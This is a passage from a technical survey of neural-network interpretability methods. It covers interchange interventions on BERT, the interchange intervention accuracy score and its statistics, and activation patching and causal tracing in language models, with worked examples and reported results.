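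The clique accounts for about 15 percent of all swaps between different examples at that site. The overall success rate is at least that high, and could be much higher, because many swaps outside the clique may also have succeeded. The result isn't directly comparable with the apparently much weaker one from 2020, when the largest clique covered 3.7 percent of MoNLI. The new sample excludes every example that BERT got wrong, and the 2020 search required more impactful pairs.

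The BiLSTM's cliques contain between 4 and 25 examples. Geiger and colleagues searched both networks for their best sites, and a search over many sites will always find some that do better than average. Since the BiLSTM's cliques are still small, the search alone evidently doesn't produce cliques of several hundred.

The other nodes fit the tree less well. The subject noun phrase has the same structure as the object noun phrase, and its words come from lists of the same size, but its largest clique is less than a fifth as big. A network that followed the tree throughout would treat the two alike. The 13 results come from 13 separate tests, each with its own best site and its own subset of examples. None of the tests shows that BERT computes the object relation and then passes it on to the next node up, as the tree requires. Showing this would require a high-level model with several intermediate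 variables at once.

### Rival hypotheses about the object noun phrase

Perhaps the layer-4 vector combines some other set of words. Geiger and colleagues tried variants of the high-level model in which they removed one or two of the four words from the variable, or added one from elsewhere in the sentence. These are some of the results:

| Words that determine the variable | Largest clique (%) |
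|---|---|
| Both object adjectives and both object nouns | 38.3 |
| The same four, plus the premise's subject noun | 37.2 |
| The same four, plus the premise's verb | 35.6 |
| The same four, without the premise's noun | 33.8 |
| The same four, without the premise's adjective | 15.8 |
| Only the premise's adjective and noun | 31.9 |
| Only the hypothesis's adjective and noun | 32.1 |
| Only the two nouns | 8.8 |

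None of the variants that Geiger and colleagues tried did better than the original. They regard this as further support for their hypothesis, and it is evidence against several rival hypotheses, such as a variable that depends only on the two nouns. But the best variant trails the original by only 11 examples in 1,000, and another random sample might reverse that gap.

A more interesting alternative is that the site holds a variable made up of only the premise's adjective and noun. BERT would then have put "stale bread" together by layer 4 but not yet compared it with anything in the hypothesis, which is a different algorithm from the one in the tree. The largest clique for this variable has 319 examples, compared with 383 for the relation between the phrases. The experiment supports the relation, though by a smaller margin than the contrast with the BiLSTM might suggest.

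### Probes found the relation almost everywhere

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes on 12,800 examples to predict the same relations from the same kinds of sites. They compared the results for the object noun phrase in heatmaps, with one cell for each layer and token position.

The probes recovered the relation at nearly every position and layer considered, and subtracting the score of a control probe made no qualitative difference. The heatmap of swap success, which covered only swaps that changed the output label, showed a strong effect at only a few sites. As on MoNLI, swaps narrowed down the candidate sites, which probes couldn't do.

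BERT may still use the relation at a site with a low swap score. If two vectors hold copies of the same relation and later layers use both, replacing one may not change the answer. The heatmaps therefore give good evidence that BERT uses the relation at the few sites where swaps work, and weaker evidence that it ignores the relation at the others.

The researchers also applied integrated gradients to BERT on pairs of sentences that differ in one word. As they expected, the vectors above that word received higher attribution scores than the others.

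### What BERT could have learned from the task alone

Geiger and colleagues start from the idea that BERT does well because it has developed something like the tree in its layers. In the conference proceedings abstract, they claim that BERT realises "parts of" the tree's causal structure, which the clique sizes support. They also conclude that neural representations encode the compositional structure of MQNLI examples, which a reader could easily take to mean that BERT discovered the structure by learning to label sentences.

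The training makes that reading doubtful. BERT was trained on labels for "stale bread" and "bread" as well as for whole sentences, and the object noun phrase test is a test for the relation between those two phrases. The researchers had good reason to include the subphrase labels, because the small training set doesn't determine every step of the tree without them. In 2019, every network they trained without such labels failed on the hardest version. But the labels put the tree's intermediate values in the training data, and BERT's accuracy of 54.51 percent without the subphrase labels suggests that it could not learn those values from the sentence labels alone.

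The subphrase labels don't fully explain these results. BERT makes its predictions from the final vector above its start token, so the labels didn't require the object relation to appear in layer 4 or above the adjective. They also didn't require BERT to use that relation when it judged a whole sentence, since it could have learned to compare short phrases and long sentences in unrelated ways. The BiLSTM learned from subphrase labels too, but its largest clique for the object noun phrase had 7 examples.

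The 2019 training procedure had no labels for the nodes representing the two pairs of quantifiers and the pair of negations. If the 2021 training followed the same procedure, BERT's negation clique of 214 examples didn't come from direct training on that variable. But negation is a simple case, because its value depends only on which of the two sentences contain "not".

The results better support the claim that a pretrained network that has learned the relations between subphrases reuses at least one of those relations inside longer sentences, on a sizeable share of the examples it gets right. Swaps on the BERT trained without subphrase labels would show how much this reuse depends on the labels. But finding no large clique there would be hard to interpret, because that network fails the task anyway.

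*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) describes the MQNLI result cautiously, saying that a BERT model learned to represent the relations between aligned subphrases only partially. Its hypothesis is that a BERT model that fully represented these relations would solve MQNLI perfectly. It proposes using swaps for training as well as analysis, by teaching BERT to give the counterfactual label when a swap replaces one of its internal values.

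## Interchange intervention accuracy as a score (2022)

The size of the largest clique depends on how many inputs the researcher samples, even when the network, the hypothesis and the share of successful swaps stay the same. Suppose 95 percent of swaps succeed and the failures are scattered at random, so that about 90 percent of pairs succeed in both directions. The formula used for the MoNLI chance estimate, with 0.9025 in place of one half, then gives a largest clique of about 70 among 1,000 inputs, or 7 percent. Among 10,000 inputs, it gives about 108, or roughly 1 percent.

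A success rate also takes less computation to measure. To find a clique, researchers need the result of every swap within the sample, or a million swaps for 1,000 inputs. A few thousand random pairs are enough for a usable estimate of the success rate.

*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, a 2022 machine learning conference paper, introduced the proportion under the name interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). The paper uses IIA to measure how far its training on swaps succeeds, and explains the new measure only briefly, as a way "to quantify partial success".

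### An average over a chosen distribution

Write b for the base, s for the source, C for the high-level model, V for its variable, N for the network and L for the site. Then

IIA = E over (b, s) ~ P of 1{ C[V ← s](b) = N[L ← s](b) }

The term 1{…} is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 if they don't, and E is the average over pairs drawn from the distribution P. The network's output here is the label with the highest logit, so its margin over the other labels doesn't affect the score.

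In the 2022 paper, P gives every ordered pair of inputs the same weight, and the researchers approximate the average with a random sample of pairs when there are too many to run. Geiger and colleagues later stated the definition for any distribution over interventions, including swaps at several sites at once. If P covers every pair and IIA is 1, the equality from the adding network holds for every pair.

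Suppose the source is always the same input as the base. The swap then replaces each value with itself, so C[V ← b](b) is just C(b) and N[L ← b](b) is just N(b). The formula becomes

IIA = the probability that C(b) = N(b)

which is the network's ordinary accuracy if C labels every input correctly. The site has dropped out of the formula, so every site in the network would get the same score. Pairs that differ very little come close to this case and test the alignment very little.

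The same network can have very different scores under different distributions. One task in the 2022 paper uses grids of four handwritten digits, in which the top-left digit determines which of the other three is the answer. The high-level variables are the four digits, and the sites are the four quadrants of an early layer. The test set contains certain digits at positions where they never appear in the training set. A network with standard training had an IIA of 88.8 percent on training data and 20.6 percent on test data. Its ordinary accuracy was 99.1 percent on training data and 0 percent on test data.

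Geiger and colleagues mention an earlier proposal, by Sander Beckers and others, to summarise the results by the largest discrepancy instead of the average. With outputs that either match or don't, one failure in a million swaps would then give the same result as a million failures. The average distinguishes these cases, but it doesn't show which inputs the failures involve.

### Correct answers with a low IIA

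The 2022 paper shows how IIA and accuracy can differ in a network small enough to check by hand. The inputs x₁ and x₂ are 0 or 1, and the output should be true only if both are 1:

h₁ = 0.45x₁ + 0.05x₂

h₂ = 0.05x₁ + 0.5x₂

output = true if h₁ + h₂ is more than 1, otherwise false

The sum is 1.05 on (1, 1) and at most 0.55 on the other three inputs, so the network is always right. The hypothesis is that h₁ stores x₁ and h₂ stores x₂. Suppose the base is (0, 1), the source is (1, 0), and we swap h₁. The high-level model has a 1 from the source and a 1 from the base, so the counterfactual label is true. The network adds 0.45 from the source to 0.5 from the base and gets 0.95, so its output is false.

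Each unit has 16 ordered pairs of inputs, which makes 32 swaps in all. Six fail, so the IIA is 26/32, or 81.25 percent. These swaps fail because each unit also carries a little of the other input. The margin on (1, 1) is so small that the network's output is correct only with this extra contribution, which a swap can remove.

The researchers found a much larger gap on MQNLI. Their high-level variable was the relation between two long phrases, such as "happily eats some stale bread" and "eats some bread". They paired this variable with the vector above the premise's verb and tried six of BERT's layers. A BERT trained to pass these swaps reached nearly 100 percent on both accuracy and IIA when the vector was at layer 6 or later. When the vector was in the first few layers, the model was less accurate on the task itself.

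The researchers trained another BERT with extra examples, which they made by moving the phrase from one sentence pair into another and labelling the result with the high-level model. This is the same exchange, made in the text before the network runs. The resulting network labelled MQNLI perfectly, but its IIA was very low. IIA therefore clearly separated two networks that accuracy couldn't distinguish, which is why the Stanford AI Lab post describes it as a more stringent test.

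The paper concludes that training on swaps is necessary for an interpretable model with high performance. The low score supports a narrower conclusion, because it is evidence against only one alignment. The extra examples did not encourage BERT to store the relation above the verb, as the other BERT's training did, so it may have stored the relation somewhere else.

### How observed runs give a site's values a meaning

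IIA compares only outputs, so researchers can calculate it without specifying how a site's values map to the variable's values. The claim of abstraction also requires this mapping, which Geiger and colleagues illustrate with a task about shapes.

The input is two pairs of shapes, and each shape is a triangle, a square or a pentagon. The correct output is true if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. The high-level model first computes whether the shapes match in the first pair (Y₁) and in the second pair (Y₂), and then checks whether Y₁ and Y₂ are equal.

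The researcher specifies the site for each variable and how the network's inputs and outputs correspond to the algorithm's. Running the network and the algorithm on the same inputs determines the rest of the alignment. For example, on the input (triangle, triangle, square, pentagon), the vector at the site for Y₁ gets the value "equal".

As with the total in the adding network, the mapping fails if one vector corresponds to two different values. For example, if the site records only the first shape, the pairs (triangle, triangle) and (triangle, square) produce the same vector, although Y₁ is "equal" for the first pair and "unequal" for the second.

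Later computation can't fix this. If we use these two inputs as sources for the same base, the network receives the same vector and gives the same output both times. But the high-level model gives opposite outputs, so one of the two swaps must fail. With shapes drawn at random, the second shape differs from the first two thirds of the time, so such a site does best by acting as if the pair were always unequal, and its IIA can't exceed 67 percent.

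The vectors in a large trained network consist of hundreds of decimal numbers, and two different inputs rarely produce identical vectors. The mapping therefore almost always exists, so its existence is weak evidence for the alignment, and the rest of the evidence has to come from the swaps.

### What an inert site scores

An IIA of 56 percent on the shapes task might look like modest evidence that a site stores Y₁, since guessing would give 50 percent. In fact an inert site gets this score. If all shapes are equally likely, a pair is equal with probability 1/3. Y₁ therefore differs between base and source with probability

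(1/3 × 2/3) + (2/3 × 1/3) = 4/9

The output depends on whether Y₁ and Y₂ agree, so any change in Y₁ changes the output. As a result, 4/9 of the pairs are impactful. A swap at an inert site doesn't change the network's answer. If the network labels every input correctly, that answer is wrong on the impactful pairs and right on the other 5/9, so the floor is 55.6 percent. On impactful pairs alone, an inert site scores 0.

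Restricting the test to impactful pairs doesn't lower the score of every wrong site. A site that stores the final answer passes whenever Y₂ is the same in base and source. This happens with probability 5/9, whether or not Y₁ differs:

| What the site does | IIA on all pairs (%) | IIA on impactful pairs (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stores Y₁ | 100 | 100 |
| Has no effect on the output | 55.6 | 0 |
| Stores the final answer | 55.6 | 55.6 |
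| Makes the output random | 50 | 50 |

The floor depends on how the researcher draws the inputs. With ten shapes instead of three, random pairs are rarely equal, so only 18 percent of swaps are impactful and an inert site scores 82 percent. With a hundred shapes, an inert site scores 98 percent.

The 81.25 percent score of the network with inputs x₁ and x₂ also looks worse when compared with the 75 percent that inert sites would have scored, since only 8 of its 32 swaps are impactful. The network succeeded on four of those eight.

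A score is therefore hard to interpret without the distribution of pairs and the floor. In the 2022 paper, for example, the researchers tried to make half of the MQNLI training pairs impactful, but they don't report the share for the pairs used to compute IIA. If half of those were impactful too, an inert site in an accurate network would score about 50 percent, so a "very low" score would mean that swaps damage the network's answers. If all of them were impactful, a "very low" score could mean that the site is inert.

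Readers also need the network's accuracy without any swap. If the network in the shapes task were right on only 90 percent of inputs, and equally accurate on impactful and other pairs, the floor would be 54.4 percent. Even a site that stores Y₁ perfectly would usually score below 100 percent, because the rest of the network makes mistakes. Researchers often avoid this by testing only inputs that the network labels correctly, as Geiger and colleagues did in 2021, but the score then applies only to those inputs.

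The choice of site can inflate the score as well. A researcher might test 36 candidate sites, as in the search on MoNLI, each on its own 100 random pairs. Even if no site has a true IIA above 55.6 percent, the best will score about 66 percent by luck. Testing the chosen site on new pairs removes this inflation, so the reported score should come from pairs that weren't used to choose the site.

### Sampling error and repeated looks

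Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, supplies the statistics for such scores. The method starts by requiring researchers to state which inputs and which interventions the average covers. If they then draw n pairs independently from this distribution, the true IIA lies within

√( ln(2/δ) / 2n )

of the measured one with probability at least 1 − δ. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05. A thousand pairs then give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, and ten thousand give 1.4. This formula, Hoeffding's inequality, doesn't apply to a million swaps among the same 1,000 inputs. Those swaps aren't independent, since each input takes part in about 2,000 of them and one unusual sentence can affect them all.

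The formula also assumes that the researcher fixes n in advance. In practice, researchers often look at the score after every few hundred swaps and stop when it seems good enough, which gives them many chances to stop on a lucky streak. Asiaee's remedy is a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that all contain the true value at once with probability at least 1 − δ. The simplest version allows the n-th interval an error probability of only

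δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²)

These probabilities add up to δ over all n, so the researcher can check the results as often as they like and stop at any point. However, the margin is wider than it would be if the sample size were fixed in advance. After 5,000 swaps, it is 4.6 points instead of 1.9.

A more efficient version uses a series of imaginary bets. For each candidate value m of the true average, a gambler starts with one unit of capital and bets against m on every new result. If m is correct, the gambler's capital has at most a 5 percent chance of ever reaching 20 units. The researcher discards every m for which the capital has reached 20 units, and the remaining values form the interval. When nearly all swaps give the same result, this interval shrinks much faster than the simple one.

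Asiaee tested both versions on a network trained to recognise handwritten digits. The high-level models were smaller networks that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer, rather than symbolic algorithms. Each test used two images and swapped each remaining unit with a fixed probability.

| How the smaller network was made | IIA, swap probability 0.5 (%) | IIA, swap probability 0.1 (%) | Samples to certify 90% at probability 0.1, simple version | Same, betting version |
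|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing the units that varied least | 68.9 | 99.0 | 1,141 | 64 |
| Merging units | 55.9 | 98.4 | 1,219 | 93 |
| Removing random units | 52.1 | 95.4 | 3,549 | 249 |

The betting version needed far fewer samples. But the choice of swap probability affected the score much more than sampling error did. The same smaller network scores 68.9 percent with one choice and 99.0 percent with the other. At a probability of 0.1, most units keep their values from the base, so the test is closer to one where base and source are the same. A high score then partly reflects the two networks' agreement on ordinary images.

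Asiaee recommends comparing two explanations by testing both on the same pairs and calculating an interval for the difference. When half of the units were swapped, merging did 3.3 points better than random removal. The simple margin was 6.7 points, too wide to tell the two methods apart, while the betting margin was 1.6 points.

If a researcher scans many sites and has no separate data, the method divides δ by the number of sites. For 36 sites and a fixed sample of 1,000 pairs, this widens the margin from 4.3 to 6.0 points.

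The method also lets researchers concentrate on swaps that seem likely to fail. They then weight each result to correct for how much more often its swap was drawn, so the average still reflects the original distribution. The benefit was small in the experiments. To establish that one explanation scored below 70 percent, a sampler that learned from earlier failures needed a median of 118 samples, compared with 88 for random sampling. To certify a score above 90 percent, it needed 3,800 samples, compared with 1,217.

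Asiaee says that a certificate concerns the estimate and doesn't establish that the explanation captures the network's causal structure. With enough pairs, the method would certify an accuracy above 55 percent for an inert site in the shapes task.

### Sorting inputs by where the swaps succeed

Two hypotheses can both score 78 percent even if one fails on scattered inputs and the other fails whenever a particular condition holds. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) return to the graphs of 2020 and 2021 to find such conditions. Among the inputs that the network answers correctly, they look for a group, or bucket, in which at least 98 percent of pairs are joined. A strict clique would require every pair to be joined, so a few stray failures would break it up.

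The search starts from each of the ten inputs with the most lines and repeatedly adds the input that keeps the group most densely connected. The largest group becomes a bucket, and the search can continue among the remaining inputs. The researchers select each bucket for its successful swaps, so a high score within it is weak evidence by itself. They therefore train a classifier to predict which bucket a new input belongs to.

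The method worked best on a task in which Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small language model, reads ten sentences such as "John fills a cup with beer" and answers a question about who filled one of the containers. The hypothesis is that the vector at the last token in layer 15 stores the position of the relevant sentence. If the source question is about the tenth sentence, swapping its vector into the base should make the model name the person in the base's tenth sentence.

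Only 24 percent of all pairs were joined. The bucket consisted mostly of questions about the first three sentences and the last, while questions about the six in between mostly fell outside it. Earlier researchers had found this pattern by examining each position separately. On new inputs, a classifier that used only the position picked out a group with an IIA of 90 percent, and one that used features of the model's activations picked out a group with an IIA of 98 percent. The hypothesis therefore holds well for a recognisable kind of question, which can't be seen from the overall score.

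Buckets can also show that a hypothesis is missing a variable. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, an older language model, to compute

o₅ = (o₁ and o₂) or o₃

where each of o₁, o₂ and o₃ states whether two tokens are equal or different. They deliberately began with a hypothesis that was too coarse, in which a site stores the final answer o₅. One site in layer 7 had an IIA of about 78 percent. The inputs there split into two buckets, according to whether "o₁ and o₂" was true.

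The split makes sense if the site stores only o₃. When "o₁ and o₂" is false, o₃ is the answer, so swapping o₃ has the same effect as swapping o₅. Failures occur only when "o₁ and o₂" differs between base and source and o₃ is false in the source. If o₁, o₂ and o₃ are independent and each is true half the time, this happens in 3/16 of swaps, which gives an IIA of 81 percent, close to the observed 78. A separate search by Li and colleagues located o₃ at this site.

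They then added "o₁ and o₂" as a variable and repeated the procedure on an earlier site, where the buckets split according to o₁. This recovered the whole formula, and they conclude that the model doesn't use the equivalent formula "(o₁ or o₃) and (o₂ or o₃)". They had to supply the task and the candidate sites, and they expect larger hypotheses with several interacting variables to be harder.

A high score within a bucket should be compared with the score an inert site would get in that bucket. In the bucket where "o₁ and o₂" is true, the answer is always true, so no swap is impactful and an inert site would pass them all. The searches of 2020 and 2021 required impactful pairs for this reason, but the algorithm Li and colleagues give does not.

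This matters most for their experiment on facts about cities in Llama-3.1-8B. They tested a part of the vector above a city's name that was meant to store the city's language, and it had an IIA of 14.3 percent on held-out data. IIA was about 98 percent in each of the buckets, which contained mainly English-speaking or mainly Spanish-speaking cities. Li and colleagues describe the representation as highly faithful for these languages. But if both cities are English-speaking, the counterfactual label is English with or without the swap, so a site that stored nothing about language would score just as well.

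## Activation patching and causal tracing, a parallel line of work (2020 to 2024)

In April 2020, the month the MoNLI study first appeared, another group, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, published *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, which used the same operation to find which parts of a language model are responsible for gender bias. They had no hypothesis about the algorithm the model uses to pick a pronoun, and measured only how much of the bias passes through each part. Other researchers then used similar swaps to study how models recall facts and choose between names. Researchers now mostly call this practice activation patching.

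### Gender bias and its mediators

Statisticians use mediation analysis to try to split a cause's total effect into a direct effect and an indirect effect through a mediator. For example, a drug may act on a disease directly, but it may also cause headaches, which lead patients to take aspirin, which affects the disease too. The aspirin is then a mediator. Vig and colleagues applied this existing method to a language model, treating single neurons and attention heads as mediators between its input and its output. Attention heads are the parallel units that make up an attention layer, and each has its own weighting of the other tokens.

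One of their prompts is "The nurse said that". GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, a ratio of about 0.14. With "man" in place of "nurse", the ratio rose to 13.1. Write b for the nurse prompt, s for the man prompt, L for the site and y for the ratio. The three effects are then

total effect = y(s) / y(b) − 1

indirect effect = y[L ← s](b) / y(b) − 1

direct effect = y[L ← b](s) / y(b) − 1

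For this prompt the total effect is about 93. The indirect effect comes from an ordinary swap, with the nurse prompt as base and the man prompt as source. The direct effect comes from the reverse swap, in which the input changes but the site keeps its old value. Vig and colleagues averaged these effects over 2,873 prompts built from 17 templates and 169 professions.

To study attention heads, they used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", which the model could continue with "was caring" or "was screaming". The base has "she" and the source has "he". The site is a head's attention weights over the earlier words, and the measure is again a ratio of two probabilities. In GPT-2 small, swapping the attention weights of only 10 heads changed the ratio as much as swapping those of all 144. The first six heads they selected were all in layers 4 and 5 of the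 model's 12 layers. In a network with random weights, the effect was not concentrated in this way.

Ten heads match the net effect of all the heads together because the researchers chose them one by one for how much each added to the effect, while many of the other 134 reduced it. This result doesn't show what the ten heads contribute, so Vig and colleagues looked at the weights of the three most influential heads. One drew mainly on the stereotypical noun, another on the words after it, and the third on the other noun.

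### How causal tracing works

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used mediation analysis to look for the place where a model recalls a fact. Their main model was GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights and completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". Their method, causal tracing, takes three runs:

1. In the clean run, give the model the prompt and record the vector at every layer and token.
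2. In the corrupted run, give it the same prompt, but add random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". (An embedding is the vector with which a token enters the first layer.) The noise has a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings. The model loses information about the subject, and the probability of "Seattle" falls.
3. In the restoration run, repeat the corrupted run with the same noise, but put back the clean vector at one layer and token. Let all later layers compute as usual, and measure how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

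The total effect is the difference in probability between the clean and corrupted runs. The indirect effect of a vector is the amount of probability that restoring it brings back:

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

Across 1,000 factual statements, the total effect averaged 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single vector at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, recovered 8.7 points on average, or nearly half. Meng and colleagues had expected strong effects in the last layers at the prompt's last token, where the model is about to answer, but not so early in the sentence. At the subject's last token, MLP contributions had an effect of up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention.

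A restored vector contains the clean results of all the layers below it, so a high score at layer 15 doesn't mean that layer 15 retrieved the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore also tested restoring a vector while keeping the MLP outputs at that token corrupted. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of it. This suggests that the effect of restoring the lowest layers depends on the MLPs in the middle layers.

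Meng and colleagues concluded that these MLPs store facts, and tested this by rewriting the weights of one of them to insert a new fact. On a standard test with 10,000 records, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8 percent of the time. This shows that the layer can hold a fact, but not that the model had stored the original fact there. They conjecture that any of the middle layers would work equally well. *Weight Patching* (2026) uses activation patching to find where information takes effect during a run, and separately intervenes on the weights to find where the information comes from.

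Later researchers have reused the method on other models. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) applied it to a two-layer toy model, found higher scores for the first MLP, and chose that MLP for its edits. But Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) write in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that few researchers still corrupt prompts with noise, mainly because noise does not always remove the information. A model can still give the right answer with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used. Meng and colleagues had reported that their results held under different noise settings.

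### A base that no high-level model can describe

Causal tracing copies activations from a clean run (the source) into a noised run on the same prompt (the base). This is the same operation on the network as an interchange intervention, but the swap has no counterpart in any high-level model of the task.

Such a model might have a variable for the subject, with values like "Space Needle" and "Colosseum", and an equation that assigns a city to each. Noise turns the subject's embedding into a vector that matches no word, so the subject variable has no value, and neither does anything computed from it. The restored vector has a meaning because it comes from a real input, but the rest of the base has none, so the high-level model can't be solved for this base and there is no counterfactual label.

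A researcher could add the value "unknown" for a noised subject and predict that restoring the right site brings "Seattle" back, but many different hypotheses about the site lead to that prediction. For example, if the two adding networks from 2021 receive the input (1, 2, 3) and noise changes the first digit to 3.7, both output 8.7 instead of 6.

| Unit | What it holds | Output after restoring its clean value | Output after a swap from (4, 5, 6) |
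|---|---|---|---|
| h₁, first network | Sum of the first two digits | 6 | 12 |
| u₂, second network | Sum of all three digits | 6 | 15 |
| u₁, second network | Sum of the first two digits, but unused | 8.7 | 6 |

Restoring h₁ or u₂ repairs the answer completely, so causal tracing gives both the highest possible score, even though one holds a partial sum and the other the total. It correctly rules out u₁, which is inert. The swap from a second real input distinguishes all three.

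In the formal theory, Geiger and colleagues classify adding noise to activations as a form of ablation, like replacing them with zeros or averages. They describe ablation with a different kind of high-level model, in which a binary variable records only whether the researcher has disturbed the site. They write that such experiments try to determine whether a network uses a concept, not how it uses it.

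### Patching between sentences with two names

Researchers can take both runs from real sentences instead of adding noise. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) did this in *Interpretability in the Wild* to study how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the logit of the right name was on average 3.56 higher than that of the other name, and it was higher in 99.3 percent of them.

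Wang and colleagues traced this behaviour to 26 attention heads, which find the names, discard the one that occurs twice and output the other. Four of these heads, which they call S-Inhibition Heads, steer later heads away from the repeated name. These four might pass on the name itself ("avoid John") or its position ("avoid the second name"). To test which, Wang and colleagues swapped the outputs of all four heads at once, using source inputs that varied the name and the position separately.

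The table gives an example of each kind of source for the base above. The last column is the logit difference averaged over many sentences. A positive number means that the base's original answer, here "Mary", has the higher logit on average.

| Source | Repeated name | Its position | Source's own answer | Logit difference after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as the base | John | Second | Mary | 3.55 |
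| Alice and Bob … Bob gave | Bob | Second | Alice | 2.45 |
| John and Mary … Mary gave | Mary | Second | John | 1.77 |
| John and Mary … John gave | John | First | Mary | −0.99 |
| Bob and Alice … Bob gave | Bob | First | Alice | −1.96 |
| Mary and John … Mary gave | Mary | First | John | −3.16 |

In the fourth row, which is the most informative, the right answer is "Mary" for both the base and the source, yet after the swap the model favours "John" on average. If the heads passed on only the repeated name, the swap should change nothing, since that name is John in both sentences. If they pass on its position, the later heads should now avoid the first name in the base, which is Mary. In the fifth row, the model again favours "John", although the source's answer is "Alice". As with the 12 in the adding network, neither input would lead to this answer without the swap.

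The name matters too, but less. Let P be 1 if the position is the same as in the base and −1 if it is reversed. Let T be 1 if the repeated name is the same, 0 if it is unrelated, and −1 if it is the other name in the base. The logit difference after a swap is then roughly

2.31P + 0.99T

with an average error of 7 percent of the original logit difference.

This experiment is very close to an interchange test. Wang and colleagues named a quantity that the site might carry and chose sources for which the two candidate quantities imply different outputs. They didn't report how often the swap produced the predicted name, which is what IIA measures. An average of −0.99 could come from a slight preference for "John" in nearly every sentence or from a strong preference in some of them. The average also doesn't show whether a third word had a higher logit than either name.

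The task remains a common test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) used it to study the sentences that GPT-2 small gets wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at 79.7 percent. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the 99.3 percent from 2022, which only requires "Mary" to score higher than "John".

### Restoring a clean value or breaking a clean run

Wang and colleagues mostly started from a sentence that the model completes correctly and inserted values that damage the answer. Causal tracing starts from a damaged run and inserts a value that repairs it. Heimersheim and Nanda call these two directions noising and denoising, even when the corrupted run uses another real prompt and involves no random noise:

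- In denoising, the base is the corrupted run and the source is the clean one. It tests whether the site is sufficient to restore the behaviour.
- In noising, the base is the clean run and the source is the corrupted one. It tests whether the site is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

The two can give opposite results for the same site. Suppose a component C computes its output from A and B, which are both 1 in the clean run and both 0 in the corrupted run. If C is an AND gate, it outputs 1 only when A and B are both 1, whereas if it is an OR gate, one of them is enough.

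| How C combines A and B | Denoising: set A to 1 while B is 0 | Noising: set A to 0 while B is 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A AND B | C stays at 0, so A seems unimportant | C falls to 0, which reveals A |
| A OR B | C rises to 1, which reveals A | C stays at 1, so A seems unimportant |

Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate the AND case with an imaginary circuit that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron in the next layer responds to the combination. Noising shows that the head, the neuron and both words are necessary. Denoising one component at a time finds only the neuron, whose clean value already combines the two words. Restoring only the head doesn't help because "Peace" is still corrupted.

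OR gates correspond to redundancy, which Wang and colleagues found in GPT-2 small. They disabled the three heads that copy the right name to the output by replacing each head's output with its average over other sentences. The logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because other heads took over the copying. This test alone would have made the three heads seem nearly irrelevant. Heimersheim and Nanda think researchers can usually work around this problem, since backup components tend to compensate only partly. They cite a study in which the backups made up for about 70 percent of the lost effect.

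AND and OR gates also show why Vig and colleagues were surprised to find that the direct and indirect effects of gender roughly add up to the total effect. If an AND gate combined a mediator with the rest of the network, changing either alone would do nothing, so both effects would be zero even though the total effect was not. With an OR gate, changing either alone would produce the whole effect, so the two effects would add up to twice the total.

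A patch that changes nothing is hard to interpret. *PatchLens* describes copying an activation from a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in" into a run on "The Colosseum is in". If the model doesn't shift towards "Paris", *PatchLens* concludes that the relevant information was encoded elsewhere. But the activation might encode that information even though patching it has no effect. It might be one input to an AND gate whose other input still comes from the Colosseum run, or the model might keep a second copy of the information at another token.

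In an interchange test, by contrast, an unchanged output can count as a success, because the high-level model also predicts when a swap should have no effect. If the hypothesis is "A AND B", for example, setting A to 1 while B is 0 should leave the output at 0. Such successes alone are weak evidence, so the test also needs pairs where the swap should change the output. The four combinations of A and B give 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and the clean and corrupted runs supply only two of them, one for each direction of patching.

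### What fixing the prediction adds

Patching measures how much a site affects the model's output. An interchange intervention tests whether the site carries a particular variable, so the researcher has to work out which output the hypothesis predicts before running the swap. Even a large effect counts against the hypothesis if the output differs from that prediction, as with the change from 6 to 15 at u₂.

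Checking which answer a language model gives after a patch can help show what the patched site holds. Suppose a patch from "The Louvre is in" makes the model complete "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris". The site might hold the landmark or the next word. To test this, a researcher can use "The Colosseum is in the country of" as the base and "The Louvre is in the city of" as the source. After the swap, the model should answer "France" if the site holds the landmark, but still answer "Paris" if it holds the next word. Recording only that "Italy" had become less likely would not distinguish the two.

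Many researchers treat activation patching and interchange intervention as the same method. Heimersheim and Nanda list interchange intervention, causal tracing and causal mediation analysis as other names for activation patching. In the 2025 journal version of the formal theory, Geiger and colleagues propose treating "activation patch" and "interchange intervention" as synonyms, although they treat ablation separately.

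They support this by showing that mediation analysis is a special case of their framework. The high-level model in mediation analysis is a chain of three variables, in which the input determines the mediator and the mediator determines the output. Under complete mediation, a site carries the whole effect of changing the input, so the chain needs no separate arrow from input to output. Swapping that site alone must then reproduce the source's output, which serves as the counterfactual label. Mediation analysis can therefore also test a high-level model.

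The argument is correct, but this high-level model is easy to satisfy. The mediator's values in the chain are the site's own activations, not interpreted as a sum, a name or a position, so any site through which all the information passes will satisfy the model. In both adding networks, for example, swapping all three hidden units at once always gives the source's answer, whichever algorithm the network uses. A model with a named partial sum, by contrast, makes a prediction that holds for only one of the two networks.

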